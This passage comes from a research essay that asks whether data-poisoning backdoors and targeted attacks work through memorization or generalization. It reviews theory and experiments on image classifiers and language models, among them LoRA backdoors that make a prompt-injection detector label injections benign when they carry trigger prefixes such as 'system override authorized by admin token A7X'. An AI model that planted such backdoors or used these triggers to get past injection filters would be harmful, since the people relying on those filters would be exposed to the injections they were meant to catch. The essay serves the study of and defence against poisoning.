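Clean data already provide much evidence about how to classify a target, because they include many ordinary inputs that resemble it. If a trigger appears in no clean example, all the evidence about it comes from the attacker.

Clean-label attacks are also hard to explain under the one-member reading, because $h^*$ fits the poisoned training set without error. A learner that only has to avoid training errors can therefore return $h^*$, and the theorem does not explain why the target would be misclassified. The extension fits best when the attacker inserts the target under a false label and the target has features that few other inputs share. The target is then nearly as far from the ordinary data as a triggered input is.

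### Memorizing a trigger word

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, also describe backdoors as memorization, this time in text classifiers. Earlier work on language models had studied the memorization of whole training samples, such as a passage containing somebody's address. Wang and colleagues extend the term to elements of a text, which can be a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a style. Write $x\oplus e$ for the text $x$ with element $e$ added. A model $M$ has $\beta$-memorization of the trigger $e$ with the label $y_t$ if

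$$\Pr\big[M(x\oplus e)=y_t\big]\ge\beta\quad\text{for every }x\text{ that lacks }e\text{ and has }M(x)\ne y_t .$$

The definition covers *every* text without the trigger, including all those that the model never trained on. That is what other researchers would call a rule. Their main theorem even gives an upper limit on what they call the generalization error of memorization, a phrase that would make little sense if memorization meant storing single examples. For a finite set of $d$ possible models and $N_e$ training texts with the trigger, the average error on unseen triggered texts exceeds the error on the poisons by less than

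$$\sqrt{\frac{\log d+\log(1/\delta)}{2N_e}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Four times as many poisons halve this limit. Wang and colleagues state the theorem in terms of how *frequent* the trigger is in the data, but the proof uses only the number of poisons, as Manoj and Blum's does.

In their experiments on SST-2, which has 6,920 film reviews for training, a trigger word or sentence in 1 to 25 poisoned reviews succeeded less than half the time. The nonsense word "tq" succeeded 89% of the time when it was in 0.85% of the reviews, or about 59, and 100% of the time when it was in 5%. They also say that triggers which differ from one text to the next rarely succeed unless the attacker controls the training process, because a model cannot memorize them through ordinary training. In their account, a model memorizes what is repeated, whether that is a whole sample or an element shared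 by different samples. This is almost the same as the distinction between exceptions and rules, in different words.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what "memorized" means. Anyone who says a trigger is memorized, in the sense used by Manoj and Blum or by Wang and colleagues, already accepts that the error carries over to new inputs that contain the trigger. The remaining question is whether the planted link is stored in capacity that the ordinary task leaves free.

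### What a model could fit and what it learns

Spare capacity means that a class contains a classifier with a backdoor, but not that training will find that classifier rather than another that fits the same data. Manoj and Blum's theorem addresses this with a general guarantee based on the VC dimension, but the guarantee is almost empty for large networks. A network with millions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the millions, so the formula would require more poisons than CIFAR-10 has images, whereas Turner and colleagues needed about 75. Manoj and Blum acknowledge, in discussing whether their defence extends to deep learning, that arguments of this type do not explain how neural networks generalize.

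Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, provides the clearest evidence that fitting the poisons is not enough. Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to print a fixed phrase whenever a sequence of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023, met a secret condition:

$$(w_1x_1+\dots+w_{16}x_{16})\bmod 1024\;\ge\;512 .$$

In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the condition held when the number in one particular position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The training data contained up to 10,000 sequences that met the condition and others that did not. The table shows how well the models distinguished the two kinds with 10,000 poisons, where 50% is chance.

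| Condition | Sequences in the training data | New sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 82–87% | 50–51% |

In the hard version, the models had enough capacity to fit most of their training labels, yet they learned nothing that worked on new sequences. They had enough data to determine the answer. By a standard bound, a learner able to check every possible set of weights would need only about 2,300 labelled sequences to get the error down to 5%, but ordinary training does not find such a rule. Kaneko also proves that any training procedure which installs a trigger condition through labels alone is a way of learning that condition from examples. When the trigger required several strings to be present together, the models needed more examples as the number of strings grew, whereas in Manoj and Blum's formula the number of poisons does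 not depend on how complicated the trigger is.

The best reply is that common triggers are simple enough for training to find, and that for those, capacity decides the outcome. If so, taking away spare capacity should block a backdoor while leaving the ordinary task intact. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, found settings where this happens. Their classifiers minimized

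$$L(\text{clean data})+\beta\,L(\text{poisons})+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $\Omega$ penalizes large weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty, and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 to bring in the poisons gradually. With a weak penalty, the classifiers learned the backdoor while $\beta$ was still small. With a strong one, they learned it slowly.

Support vector machines with a curved boundary had high accuracy on clean images and a low attack success rate when the penalty was strong and the boundary was smooth, even with 10% of the data poisoned. Fewer combinations of penalty and smoothness gave this result when the trigger was larger or more visible. Linear classifiers had to increase their weights to learn the backdoor. Both findings agree with the margin argument, in which a small trigger requires large weights.

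The evidence from deep networks is weaker. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two networks for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on photographs in ten classes, with 5% of the data poisoned. The backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images in ResNet-18 and on 72% in the larger ResNet-50. The larger network was also more accurate on the ordinary task (98% against 96%), so it may have been better at learning in general. With 15% poisoned, the gap was smaller, and the backdoor worked on 88% and 94% of triggered images. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the fraction of poisons matters, but their data sets had a fixed size, so the number of poisons rose with the fraction. A learner that trades off errors against a penalty might also respond to the fraction, unlike Manoj and Blum's error-free learner.

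These experiments support the claim that a backdoor needs spare capacity, at least in simple classifiers. They included only trigger backdoors, so they do not show whether poisoning aimed at a single target uses the same capacity. A penalty strong enough to block a trigger might also prevent a model from learning rare but genuine patterns.

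## The case that both are generalization

In a clean-label targeted attack, the training data contain no error for a model to memorize, because every label is correct and the target is not among the examples. When Geiping and colleagues made a network classify a photograph of an otter as a dog, the network had never trained on that photograph. It must have inferred the label from other photographs, and researchers ordinarily call this generalization. A working trigger also changes the answer for inputs the network has never seen, so both attacks may work by generalization, as Chen and colleagues suggested for noisy copies of a photograph.

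### Wrong answers from correct labels

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which correctly labeled training data alone produces an error on a chosen input. Inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the learner assumes that the positive ones form a single interval, but every point is actually negative. The learner labels as positive the longest interval that contains no negative training example.

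Suppose the clean training examples lie at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.88 (the numbers are invented). The longest gap runs from 0.1 to 0.4, so the learner labels that gap positive and correctly labels a target at 0.5 negative. The attacker then adds two points, at 0.25 and 0.75, both correctly labelled negative. These split the two longer gaps. The gap from 0.4 to 0.6 is now the longest, so the learner labels the target positive.

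The attack exploits the learner's preference for long intervals. It doesn't imitate a mislabelled target, because both poisons lie further from the target than the clean examples at 0.4 and 0.6 do, and no training example has the positive label. The error covers every point between 0.4 and 0.6, not only the target.

Any target outside the training data is open to this attack, even though the learner's overall error stays small. A learner that prefers the *shortest* interval is much safer. With $m$ clean examples, the attacker can cause errors on only about $1/m$ of inputs, up to logarithmic factors. Both learners fit the same training data without error, so they differ only in how they generalize. Blum and colleagues also proved that even if the attacker adds only one correctly labelled point, the number of clean examples a support vector machine needs to keep most inputs safe can grow exponentially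 with the number of input dimensions.

None of this proves that attacks on deep networks work the same way. The closest experiment is the variant of MetaPoison that altered only images from the target's own class, and it had to alter all of them.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied the idea of an absent target to language models so that the owner of a dataset could tell whether somebody had trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret one-token answer, then adds texts whose gradients resemble the gradient of this pair. The pair itself never appears in the data.

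The experiment used four such secrets, and these texts made up 0.003% of the training tokens. A model with 360 million parameters ranked the secret answers very high. The probability that an unpoisoned model would do as well by chance was as low as $10^{-14}$. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried random texts that each contained one token of the prompt and the answer token, in the right positions. With these, the probability was never lower than $10^{-4}$, so the main method does more than pair up parts of the secret. Adding the secret itself to the data worked best. The test checked whether the answer was among the model's most likely predictions (up to 20), so it shows that the model had learned something about the secret, but not that it would reliably give the answer.

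### Memorization by proxy

In gradient matching, the attacker designs the poisons to have the same effect as one mislabelled photograph. Geiping and colleagues write that the poisons "mimic the gradient" of the target, and that without a limit on pixel changes, the best poison would be an exact copy of the target. One could therefore object that the network still memorizes the target, but through the poisons.

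For feature collision, this is almost literally true. In the dog-and-fish experiment, a last layer trained without the poison would presumably call it a fish, because its features are nearly those of the target, while one trained with the poison calls it a dog. The poison's own label would then score close to 1 on Feldman's measure. The network memorizes a correct label for the poison, and the target gets that label too. (Shafahi and colleagues did not measure this; it follows from how the attack works.)

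But memorization can also help a network generalize, as Feldman argued for rare kinds of input. He assumes that a label learned for one member of a group of similar inputs tends to carry over to the others. For an example $x$ from a group with $\ell$ members in the training data, his condition is

$$\text{TV}\big(h(x),\,h(x')\big)\le 1-\lambda_\ell ,$$

where $x'$ is a random member of the same group and TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the predictions for $x$ and $x'$ differ in distribution over repeated training. If $\lambda_1=1$, memorizing one example settles the label of its whole group. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images whose accuracy depended strongly on a memorized training image, and 1,298 of them depended on only one. A feature-collision poison affects its target in the same way, except that the attacker has faked the similarity.

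Gradient matching is harder to classify. If the gradients matched perfectly, training would produce the same model as inserting the mislabelled target into the data. Identical models cannot differ in whether they contain an exception, so the target's absence from the data would not be evidence of what the model had learned. This is the best argument for the objection, but in practice the gradients match only roughly, so the models may differ.

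Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tried different combinations of 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 to find the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. When the victim trained from scratch on gradient-matching poisons, the smallest subset contained only 8% of them, or about 40. When the victim trained only the last layer on Bullseye Polytope poisons, the smallest subset contained around 90%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parameters involved, because a small change to an image can rarely make its gradient match the target's across a whole network but often can for one layer.

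The gradients of the effective poisons became more like the target's during training. This supports the objection, since the poisons that mattered were the ones that imitated the target best. But the objection is about what the attacker put into the data. The network still had to infer an answer about a photograph it had never seen from about 40 correctly labelled ones, even if that inference holds for only one input.

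### Removing one poison or all of them

To measure what the poisons do together, one can extend Feldman and Zhang's influence from a single training example to the whole poison set $P$:

$$\text{infl}(P)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}\big[h(x^t)=y^{adv}\big]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus P)}\big[h(x^t)=y^{adv}\big].$$

If the poisons make up most of a class, as they did in the ImageNet attack, it would be fairer to replace them with the original images than to delete them, because deletion also removes ordinary evidence about that class.

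To see why the whole set matters, suppose an attack uses 50 poisons and a researcher trains 100 models at each of four settings.

| Poisons left in the data | Models that give the target the attacker's label | Fall from the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | |
| 49 | 89 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 55 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Each of the 50 poisons has an influence of only 0.01 when measured alone. These influences add up to 0.50, well below the poisons' joint influence of 0.90.

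This problem also occurs outside poisoning. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) describes how removing one of two identical training examples changes nothing, but removing both changes the model a great deal. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) makes the same point about clusters of similar examples. It also reports that, in tests on groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, a standard estimate of influence usually understated a group's actual effect.

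A backdoor shows the same pattern. In the linear example, the trigger's weight is 1.961 with 50 different carriers, 1.960 with 49, and 0 with none. The simplest form of memorization shows it too. If a model trains on ten mislabelled copies of a target, removing one copy has almost no effect on its prediction for that target.

Ordinary predictions can also depend on a group of training examples. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) presents a search for the smallest group whose removal would flip a given prediction, with no attacker involved. A high score for the poison set therefore does not distinguish memorization from generalization, any more than it distinguishes targeted attacks from backdoors.

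### Triggers as natural features

The argument that backdoors are generalization starts with the trigger's resemblance to the features a model is supposed to learn. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images tended to classify photographs of other things as cats when they added a hat. The training data still looked like a plausible collection in which the cats happened to wear hats.

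Some triggers work without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Training uses only the data, so a model presumably learns a planted trigger the same way it learns an equally predictive natural feature.

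That makes learning a trigger as much generalization as learning any other feature, but a network may have to memorize rare natural features.

Khaddaj and colleagues then proposed an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as having cat ears. Let $S'$ be a random subset of the training data, $z$ an example with the feature, and $f(z;S')$ the margin by which a model trained on $S'$ favours $z$'s recorded label. Then

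$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S')\,\big|\,S'\text{ has exactly }k\text{ examples with }\phi,\; z\notin S'\big],$$

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

The strength $s_\phi(k)$ is the average gain from one more training example with the feature. The assumption is that, at a certain $k$, the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in equally many examples. This is partly justified because any successful trigger must be strong at some $k$. Without poisons, the model rarely gives the attacker's label to triggered images, and with all of them it usually does, so $g_\phi$ must rise steeply at some point in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger.

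Unlike Feldman's measure, this one tests a model only on examples it never trained on ($z\notin S'$). Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed their labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more poisons a model had trained on, the more strongly it gave the attacker's label to the poisons it had not trained on. Its outputs on clean images did not change. If each poison had been a separate exception, training on one would not have helped with the others.

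Their detection method looks for this mutual support. It first estimates how much each training image raises or lowers the model's output on every other image. It then searches for groups of images that strongly raise one another's outputs, scores each image by how often it appears in such groups, and deletes the highest-scoring images.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, both mislabelled and clean-label, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. The probability that a random poisoned image outscored a random clean one ranged from 74% to 96%. They usually deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the images and then retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by two or three percentage points. An older method, ISPL, was slightly more accurate on triggered images for six of the attacks but less accurate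 for the other two, reaching only 71% on one of them.

The assumption failed in one test. When 5% of the images were poisoned with wrong labels, a random half of the data contained so many poisons that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, although the backdoor worked very well. This is the same problem as with the 50 poisons, but in real data. Using smaller subsets, with 30% of the data, restored the measured strength.

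The search for mutual support might distinguish the two attacks where the poison-set measure cannot. Carriers support one another because they share a trigger, but clean-label targeted poisons only need to support a target outside the training set. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of effective poisons became very different from one another early in training, which suggests that such poisons don't form a mutually supporting group. This is a guess, because Khaddaj and colleagues tested the search only on backdoors. The search would not distinguish mislabelled copies of the target from backdoor carriers, since each copy supports the others perfectly.

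Some researchers try to separate planted triggers from natural features. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a method that compares the internal features that distinguish one class from another with those that change when a candidate trigger is added to the first class. If the two sets overlap enough, the method treats the trigger as natural. The tennis ball would probably pass as natural, because a ball distinguishes that class from others. But the method relies on an assumption about what natural triggers are like, so it is compatible with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument.

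Calling a trigger a feature also does not settle how broad that feature is. *Lilith* (2026) points out that most reported success rates were measured with the exact trigger from training. These rates show that the behaviour transfers to new carriers, but not that it would transfer to a new trigger.

### Installing a trigger as learning its condition

Kaneko's lemma, that installing a trigger through labels is a way of learning its condition, connects backdoors to generalization more directly. Write $V(x)=1$ if an input meets the trigger condition and $V(x)=0$ if it does not. The attacker draws inputs at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$, labels them according to $V$, and trains a model on this sample $S$. Let $B$ be a simple check of whether the model misbehaves on a given input, for instance by printing a fixed phrase. The lemma says that

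$$h_S(x)=B\big(\text{Train}(S),\,x\big)$$

is a learner for $V$. If the backdoor fails to fire on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[h_S(x)\ne V(x)\big]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

The proof is short. The model gets information about $V$ only through the labels in $S$, so the whole procedure is a learning algorithm that turns labelled examples into a classifier. The classifier's errors are exactly the cases where the backdoor fires when it shouldn't or fails to fire when it should, which gives the bound. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a condition from examples, no efficient attacker can install it this way.

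In one of Kaneko's experiments, the condition depended on the number in one secret position. Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B printed the phrase for 87% of new sequences that met the condition and 5% of those that did not. Half of the sequences met the condition, so the model responded correctly to 91% of them overall.

The four models in this experiment were at chance on new sequences with 10 poisons, 53–62% accurate with 100, and 68–83% accurate with 1,000. Kaneko also trained these models to say "yes" or "no" depending on whether a sequence met the condition, using the same number of examples. At the largest sample size they reached 85–93% accuracy, close to the backdoored models' 86–94%. With sixteen secret weights, the backdoor had failed on new sequences, and the models stayed at chance on the yes-or-no task too. A model could therefore learn to act on the condition if it could learn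 to recognize it, and vice versa.

Kaneko found the same match for triggers that required up to ten strings to appear together. Kaneko used six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 examples. For each number of strings, the two tasks reached 5% error at the same sample size or at adjacent ones.

Three published text attacks with triggers less obvious than a fixed string also gave similar results for the two tasks. Kaneko used 10,000 triggered examples for each attack and averaged the results over the four models.

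| Trigger | New triggered texts on which the backdoor fired | Other texts on which it fired | Accuracy of the yes-or-no models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical template | 84% | 12% | 84% |
| Writing style | 76% | 18% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern across many words | 89% | 9% | 88% |

Backdoors triggered by a style or sentence structure are good evidence for generalization, because two texts can have the same style or structure but share few words. To recognize the trigger in a new text, a model must have learned what the poisoned texts had in common.

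The lemma covers fewer attacks than its wording might suggest. It requires the poisoned inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later tests the backdoor, and Kaneko explicitly excludes inputs that the attacker has optimized against the condition, as in gradient matching. The labels in gradient matching are all correct, and only the pixel changes contain information about which otter is the target. Clean-label backdoors seem to fall outside the lemma too, since the attacker adds the trigger to one class in training and to other classes at test time.

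The lemma does cover a target inserted under a false label, but it is nearly trivial in that case. Suppose the condition is "this input is exactly $x_0$", and $\mathcal D$ produces $x_0$ half the time and ordinary inputs the other half. A model that stores $x_0$ with its false label makes no errors on new draws from $\mathcal D$, because every triggered draw is $x_0$ again. By the lemma's definition, the model has learned the condition, although it has only stored one input.

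## How far each planted error spreads, and which targets resist

The three views differ on which other inputs a planted error will reach. If a targeted error is an exception, it should reach only near copies of the target. A rule should apply to new inputs that carry the trigger and, if it is broad, to altered triggers too. If both attacks are generalization, a targeted error should spread to any input with the features that link the target to the poisons. The capacity view predicts least, because it allows memorized sets of any size.

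Backdoor papers routinely test triggers in new inputs, so there is little doubt that the triggers work there. Researchers have paid much less attention to how poisoning affects inputs similar to the target, or to what happens when the trigger itself changes after training.

### Around the target

A direct test would train models with and without the poisons and compare their predictions on inputs at various distances from the target. One could measure

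$$A(r)=\Pr\big[h_{\text{poisoned}}(x)\neq h_{\text{clean}}(x)\;\big|\;d(x,x^t)\approx r\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance in a clean network's feature space. Two clean models also disagree on some inputs, so the researcher would have to subtract that background rate. For an exception, the remainder should be large only when $r$ is close to zero.

Few papers report how far a planted error spreads around its target. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that their attacks do not degrade performance on other examples, but accuracy on a whole test set is a poor measure of what happens to the examples most similar to the target. Nearly all the available measurements use altered copies of the target. Chen and colleagues planted an error for a single photograph, and the model made the same error on every noisy copy they tried. The errors that Schwarzschild and colleagues planted often disappeared when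 they mirrored the target.

*VenoMave* (2020) poisons a speech recognizer so that it mishears one chosen recording. To imitate playing the recording aloud, the researchers added the echoes of three simulated rooms, with four reverberation times and random positions for the loudspeaker and microphone. The attack succeeded 86.67% of the time on the original file and less often, 33.33–73.33% of the time, on the echoing versions, although the researchers had not accounted for room acoustics when making the poisons. All three figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 attempts.

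Photographs of one object from different angles are a harder test. Aghakhani and colleagues found that targeting five views of a car instead of one raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points when the victim trained only its last layer. The error from a single view must therefore miss many other views. They also report a 51% success rate for a single-view attack on victims that retrained every layer, but do not say clearly whether they tested it on unseen views.

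Huang and colleagues found that MetaPoison still worked fairly well when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images. The poisons can therefore work after being altered, but this does not show whether an altered *target* would still get the wrong label.

These results are consistent with a learned exception that also covers slightly altered versions of the target and weakens as the changes get larger. They don't show what happens to different photographs that lie close to the target in feature space, or to the rest of the target's class. The common belief that a targeted error leaves these inputs unaffected may well be right, but there is little direct evidence for it.

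### Steady and unsteady targets

We have better evidence about which targets are vulnerable. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues break down the 79% average success rate of gradient matching. They took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and tried to make networks misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. For each pair of photograph and wrong label, they poisoned 1% of the training data and trained eight networks. The attack succeeded on all eight networks for 58.67% of the pairs, but on less than 40% of the networks for 17.44%.

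Xu and colleagues then looked for a way to predict the difficulty without running an attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions that clean networks make on the target over the whole of their training. With $M$ networks and $N$ epochs,

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(m,n)\text{ with }f_{m,n}(x^t)=y^t}{MN},$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after epoch $n$ and $y^t$ is the target's true label. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, which gives 4,000 predictions per photograph. If 3,600 of them are correct, the EPA is 0.9. A photograph that networks learn early and never lose scores close to 1, and one that keeps changing label scores lower. A second measure, for defenders who do not know the true label, uses the most frequent prediction in its place.

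In each class, the 50 photographs with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest were attacked with gradient matching. Among the planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA photographs and 94% of the time on the low-EPA ones.

| EPA of the car | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9988 | 22% |
| 0.6775 | 90% |
| 0.0275 | 99% |

The third car is a problem for this comparison because clean networks called it a car in fewer than 3% of their predictions, so it was already misclassified before anybody poisoned the data. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of photograph and label, the clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations from a later analysis, but apparently not from this one.

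Their experiments with frozen features avoid this problem by using only photographs that all 100 clean models classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA targets and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%, respectively. The unsteady, low-EPA targets are therefore easier to poison, even when clean models end up classifying them correctly.

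The extremes make the relationship look stronger than it is for ordinary photographs. In a random sample of 200 planes, the correlation between EPA and success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. On TinyImageNet, the pattern did not hold. For one of the wrong labels, gradient matching succeeded more often on the steadiest targets (66%) than on the least steady (25%). Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few photographs per class to learn stable predictions.

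### Distance and budget

EPA also doesn't account for which wrong label the attacker wants, although that choice greatly affects how often attacks succeed. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried Bullseye Polytope on all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it caused targets to be misclassified as airplanes in 59 of 360 attempts and as trucks in 209 of 360. Xu and colleagues therefore added two measures that depend on the wrong label.

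The first, poisoning distance, asks how large a single training step on the mislabelled target would have to be to change the prediction:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0 : f(x^t;\,w_c-\eta g)=y^{adv}\},\qquad g=\nabla_w L\big(f(x^t;w_c),y^{adv}\big).$$

$w_c$ is the clean model's parameters. In the two-parameter example of gradient matching, the otter at (1, 2) had a score of −1 and a gradient of (−0.73, −1.46). A step of size $\eta$ raises its score to $-1+3.65\eta$. The score reaches zero at $\eta=0.27$, so $\delta$ is about 0.27. Computing $\delta$ doesn't require the training data or any poisons.

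The second measure starts from the parameters $w_p$ that this step produces. For training to settle there, the poisons' gradients would have to cancel those of the clean data. Each poison can cancel only so much, so the poisoned share of the data must be at least

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{w_p\cdot g(D_c)}{K},\,0\right\},$$

where $g(D_c)$ is the average gradient of the clean data at $w_p$, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the number of classes. This is a lower limit for reaching those particular parameters. Other parameters might also misclassify the target, and fewer poisons might be enough to reach them.

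For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest wrong label to induce with the easiest. Each measure ranked the two labels correctly for eight classes. But the averages mostly differed by less than the spread between photographs, so neither measure is very informative about a single target.

Steady targets took 50 times as many poisoned images as unsteady ones to reach a similar success rate. Xu and colleagues tested ten photographs of each kind with different shares of poisoned data. The attack succeeded 72.5% of the time on the steady photographs with 5% of the data poisoned (2,500 images), and 70% of the time on the unsteady ones with 0.1% poisoned (50 images).

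### Would a stored exception depend on its surroundings?

If a network could store an answer for one input without changing how it handles others, an attack's success should depend little on how consistently clean networks classify that input. These results are evidence against such an isolated exception, at least for clean-label attacks, the only kind Xu and colleagues tested. A network trained on the target itself with a false label might fit it regardless of its EPA.

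But exceptions can depend on the surrounding data too. In the linear example of a mislabelled target, suppose that the target lies at $(-m,0,1)$, where a larger $m$ means stronger evidence for its true label. To give it a score of 1, the classifier needs a weight of $1+m$ on the feature that only the target has. The weight is 1.2 when $m=0.2$ and 4 when $m=3$. The error still affects only the target, yet it costs more to plant where the other data contradict it more strongly. (This is an inference from the example, not a result from the papers.)

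However, the final strength of the evidence doesn't fully explain which photographs resist. In one test, Xu and colleagues tried to make networks classify planes as birds, and compared high-EPA planes with lower-EPA ones that the finished clean network also classified very confidently. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA planes and 91% of the time on the lower-EPA ones, even though the clean network's average confidence was slightly higher for the lower-EPA group (0.9999 versus 0.9985). How the networks came to classify a photograph correctly made more difference than how confident they were at the end.

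Aghakhani and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation for the frozen-feature setting. Their attack mostly failed when the victim's training data contained images of the target's own class very close to the target. In most of these failures, the victim classified some of the poisons as the target's class. Increasing the number of poisons from three to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 57.75%, although the poisons surrounded the target no better than before. Stronger pixel changes hardly helped beyond a certain point. They conclude that adding poisons helps because the poisons are then more likely to outnumber the correctly labelled images around the target.

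This would also explain why unsteady photographs are easy targets. Feldman and Zhang found test images whose correct classification depended largely on a single training image. If the correct classification of an unsteady photograph also depends on only a few training images, the poisons have little to outweigh. Nobody in these studies counted the supporting images for high- and low-EPA targets, so the link is a guess.

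If the guess is right, how far the error spreads should depend on the target. A poorly supported target probably has few close neighbours whose labels could also change, while an attack strong enough to change the label of a well-supported target might change the labels of some of the many similar images around it. Measuring $A(r)$ separately for steady and unsteady targets would test this.

### Which part of the trigger matters

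Xu and colleagues left backdoors out of their study because a backdoor's difficulty depends mainly on the trigger and less on the input that contains it. For backdoors, the corresponding question is how much of the trigger has to stay the same. Entirely different glasses did not trigger the backdoor in Chen and colleagues' network, but that test does not show how much the original glasses could change before they stopped working as a trigger.

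Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, searched for that boundary in a Qwen language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lelle fine-tuned it with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. The model's task was to label prompts as harmless or as injections, which are attempts to override a language model's instructions. The poisons were injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and had the label "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.)

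Lelle then put 42 prefixes in front of injections from the test data. Some cited other RFCs, some cited other technical standards in the same format, and some were legal references or random phrases. The table shows how often models trained with different numbers of poisons labelled these injections benign.

| Prefix | 15 poisons | 20 poisons | 25 poisons | 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger from training | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
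| Other RFC, with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC, without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standard, with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrase | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 50 poisons, the model had learned something close to "a prompt that cites an RFC is benign". Changing the capitalization or spacing made no difference. Citing standards from other organizations rarely worked, although Lelle had expected the model to learn the general form of a technical citation. These citations still worked more often than random phrases, so the rule extended slightly beyond RFCs.

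The rule was narrower with fewer poisons. At 20 poisons, other RFC citations worked about half as often as the exact trigger, and at 50 they worked almost as often. Lelle suggests that the model first nearly memorizes the phrase and later relies on the RFC token alone. The evidence for this is weak, because each column describes one trained model and results varied considerably between training runs with about 20 poisons.

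Every poison contained exactly the same phrase, so a model that required the whole phrase would have fitted the training data just as well. The breadth of the rule must therefore have come from the model and its training, and another model learned a different rule. When Lelle used the same trigger on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, two of three training runs produced a reliable backdoor, which responded to the token "per" at the start of a prompt. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", a meaningless control Lelle had included, worked 85–90% of the time, because Llama splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per". The trigger citation in capitals worked only 5–8% of the time.

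A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", taught the Qwen model a narrower rule. In one run, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, and replacing "authorized" with "approved" or "A7X" with "A7Z" lowered this only to 78%. Capital letters lowered it to 42%. No other type of prefix worked more than 3% of the time. Lelle suspects that the model needed several words together because the phrase has no single rare word to rely on.

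The attacker decides what the poisoned examples have in common, but does not fully control which shared feature the model will use. The trigger therefore looks more like an ordinary learned feature than a stored string. For the same reason, testing one altered trigger on one model gives little evidence of how broad backdoors are in general.

Lelle's experiments also give some support to the capacity view. With 25 poisons, halving the adapter's rank, which halves the number of weights it adds, cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 53%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%. The smaller adapter had enough capacity for the real task but apparently not for a reliable backdoor as well.

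### Triggers that the model never trained on

*Lilith* (July 2026) tried to make a backdoor as broad as possible. Each victim model trained on a single trigger, and the researchers then tested it on a family of altered triggers that appeared nowhere in its training data. Before poisoning any data, they used a separate model to find a trigger that moved images into a compact region of feature space, well inside the attacker's target class. They used the same model to choose altered triggers that moved images into that region.

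A simple condition describes when an altered trigger should work. Let $a$ be the distance in feature space between the average image with the original trigger and the average image with the altered one. Let $r$ be the radius around the second average that contains all but a share $\delta$ of the images with the altered trigger. At the first average, the attacker's class leads the runner-up by a score of $\gamma$, and no class score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. If

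$$a+r<\frac{\gamma}{2L},$$

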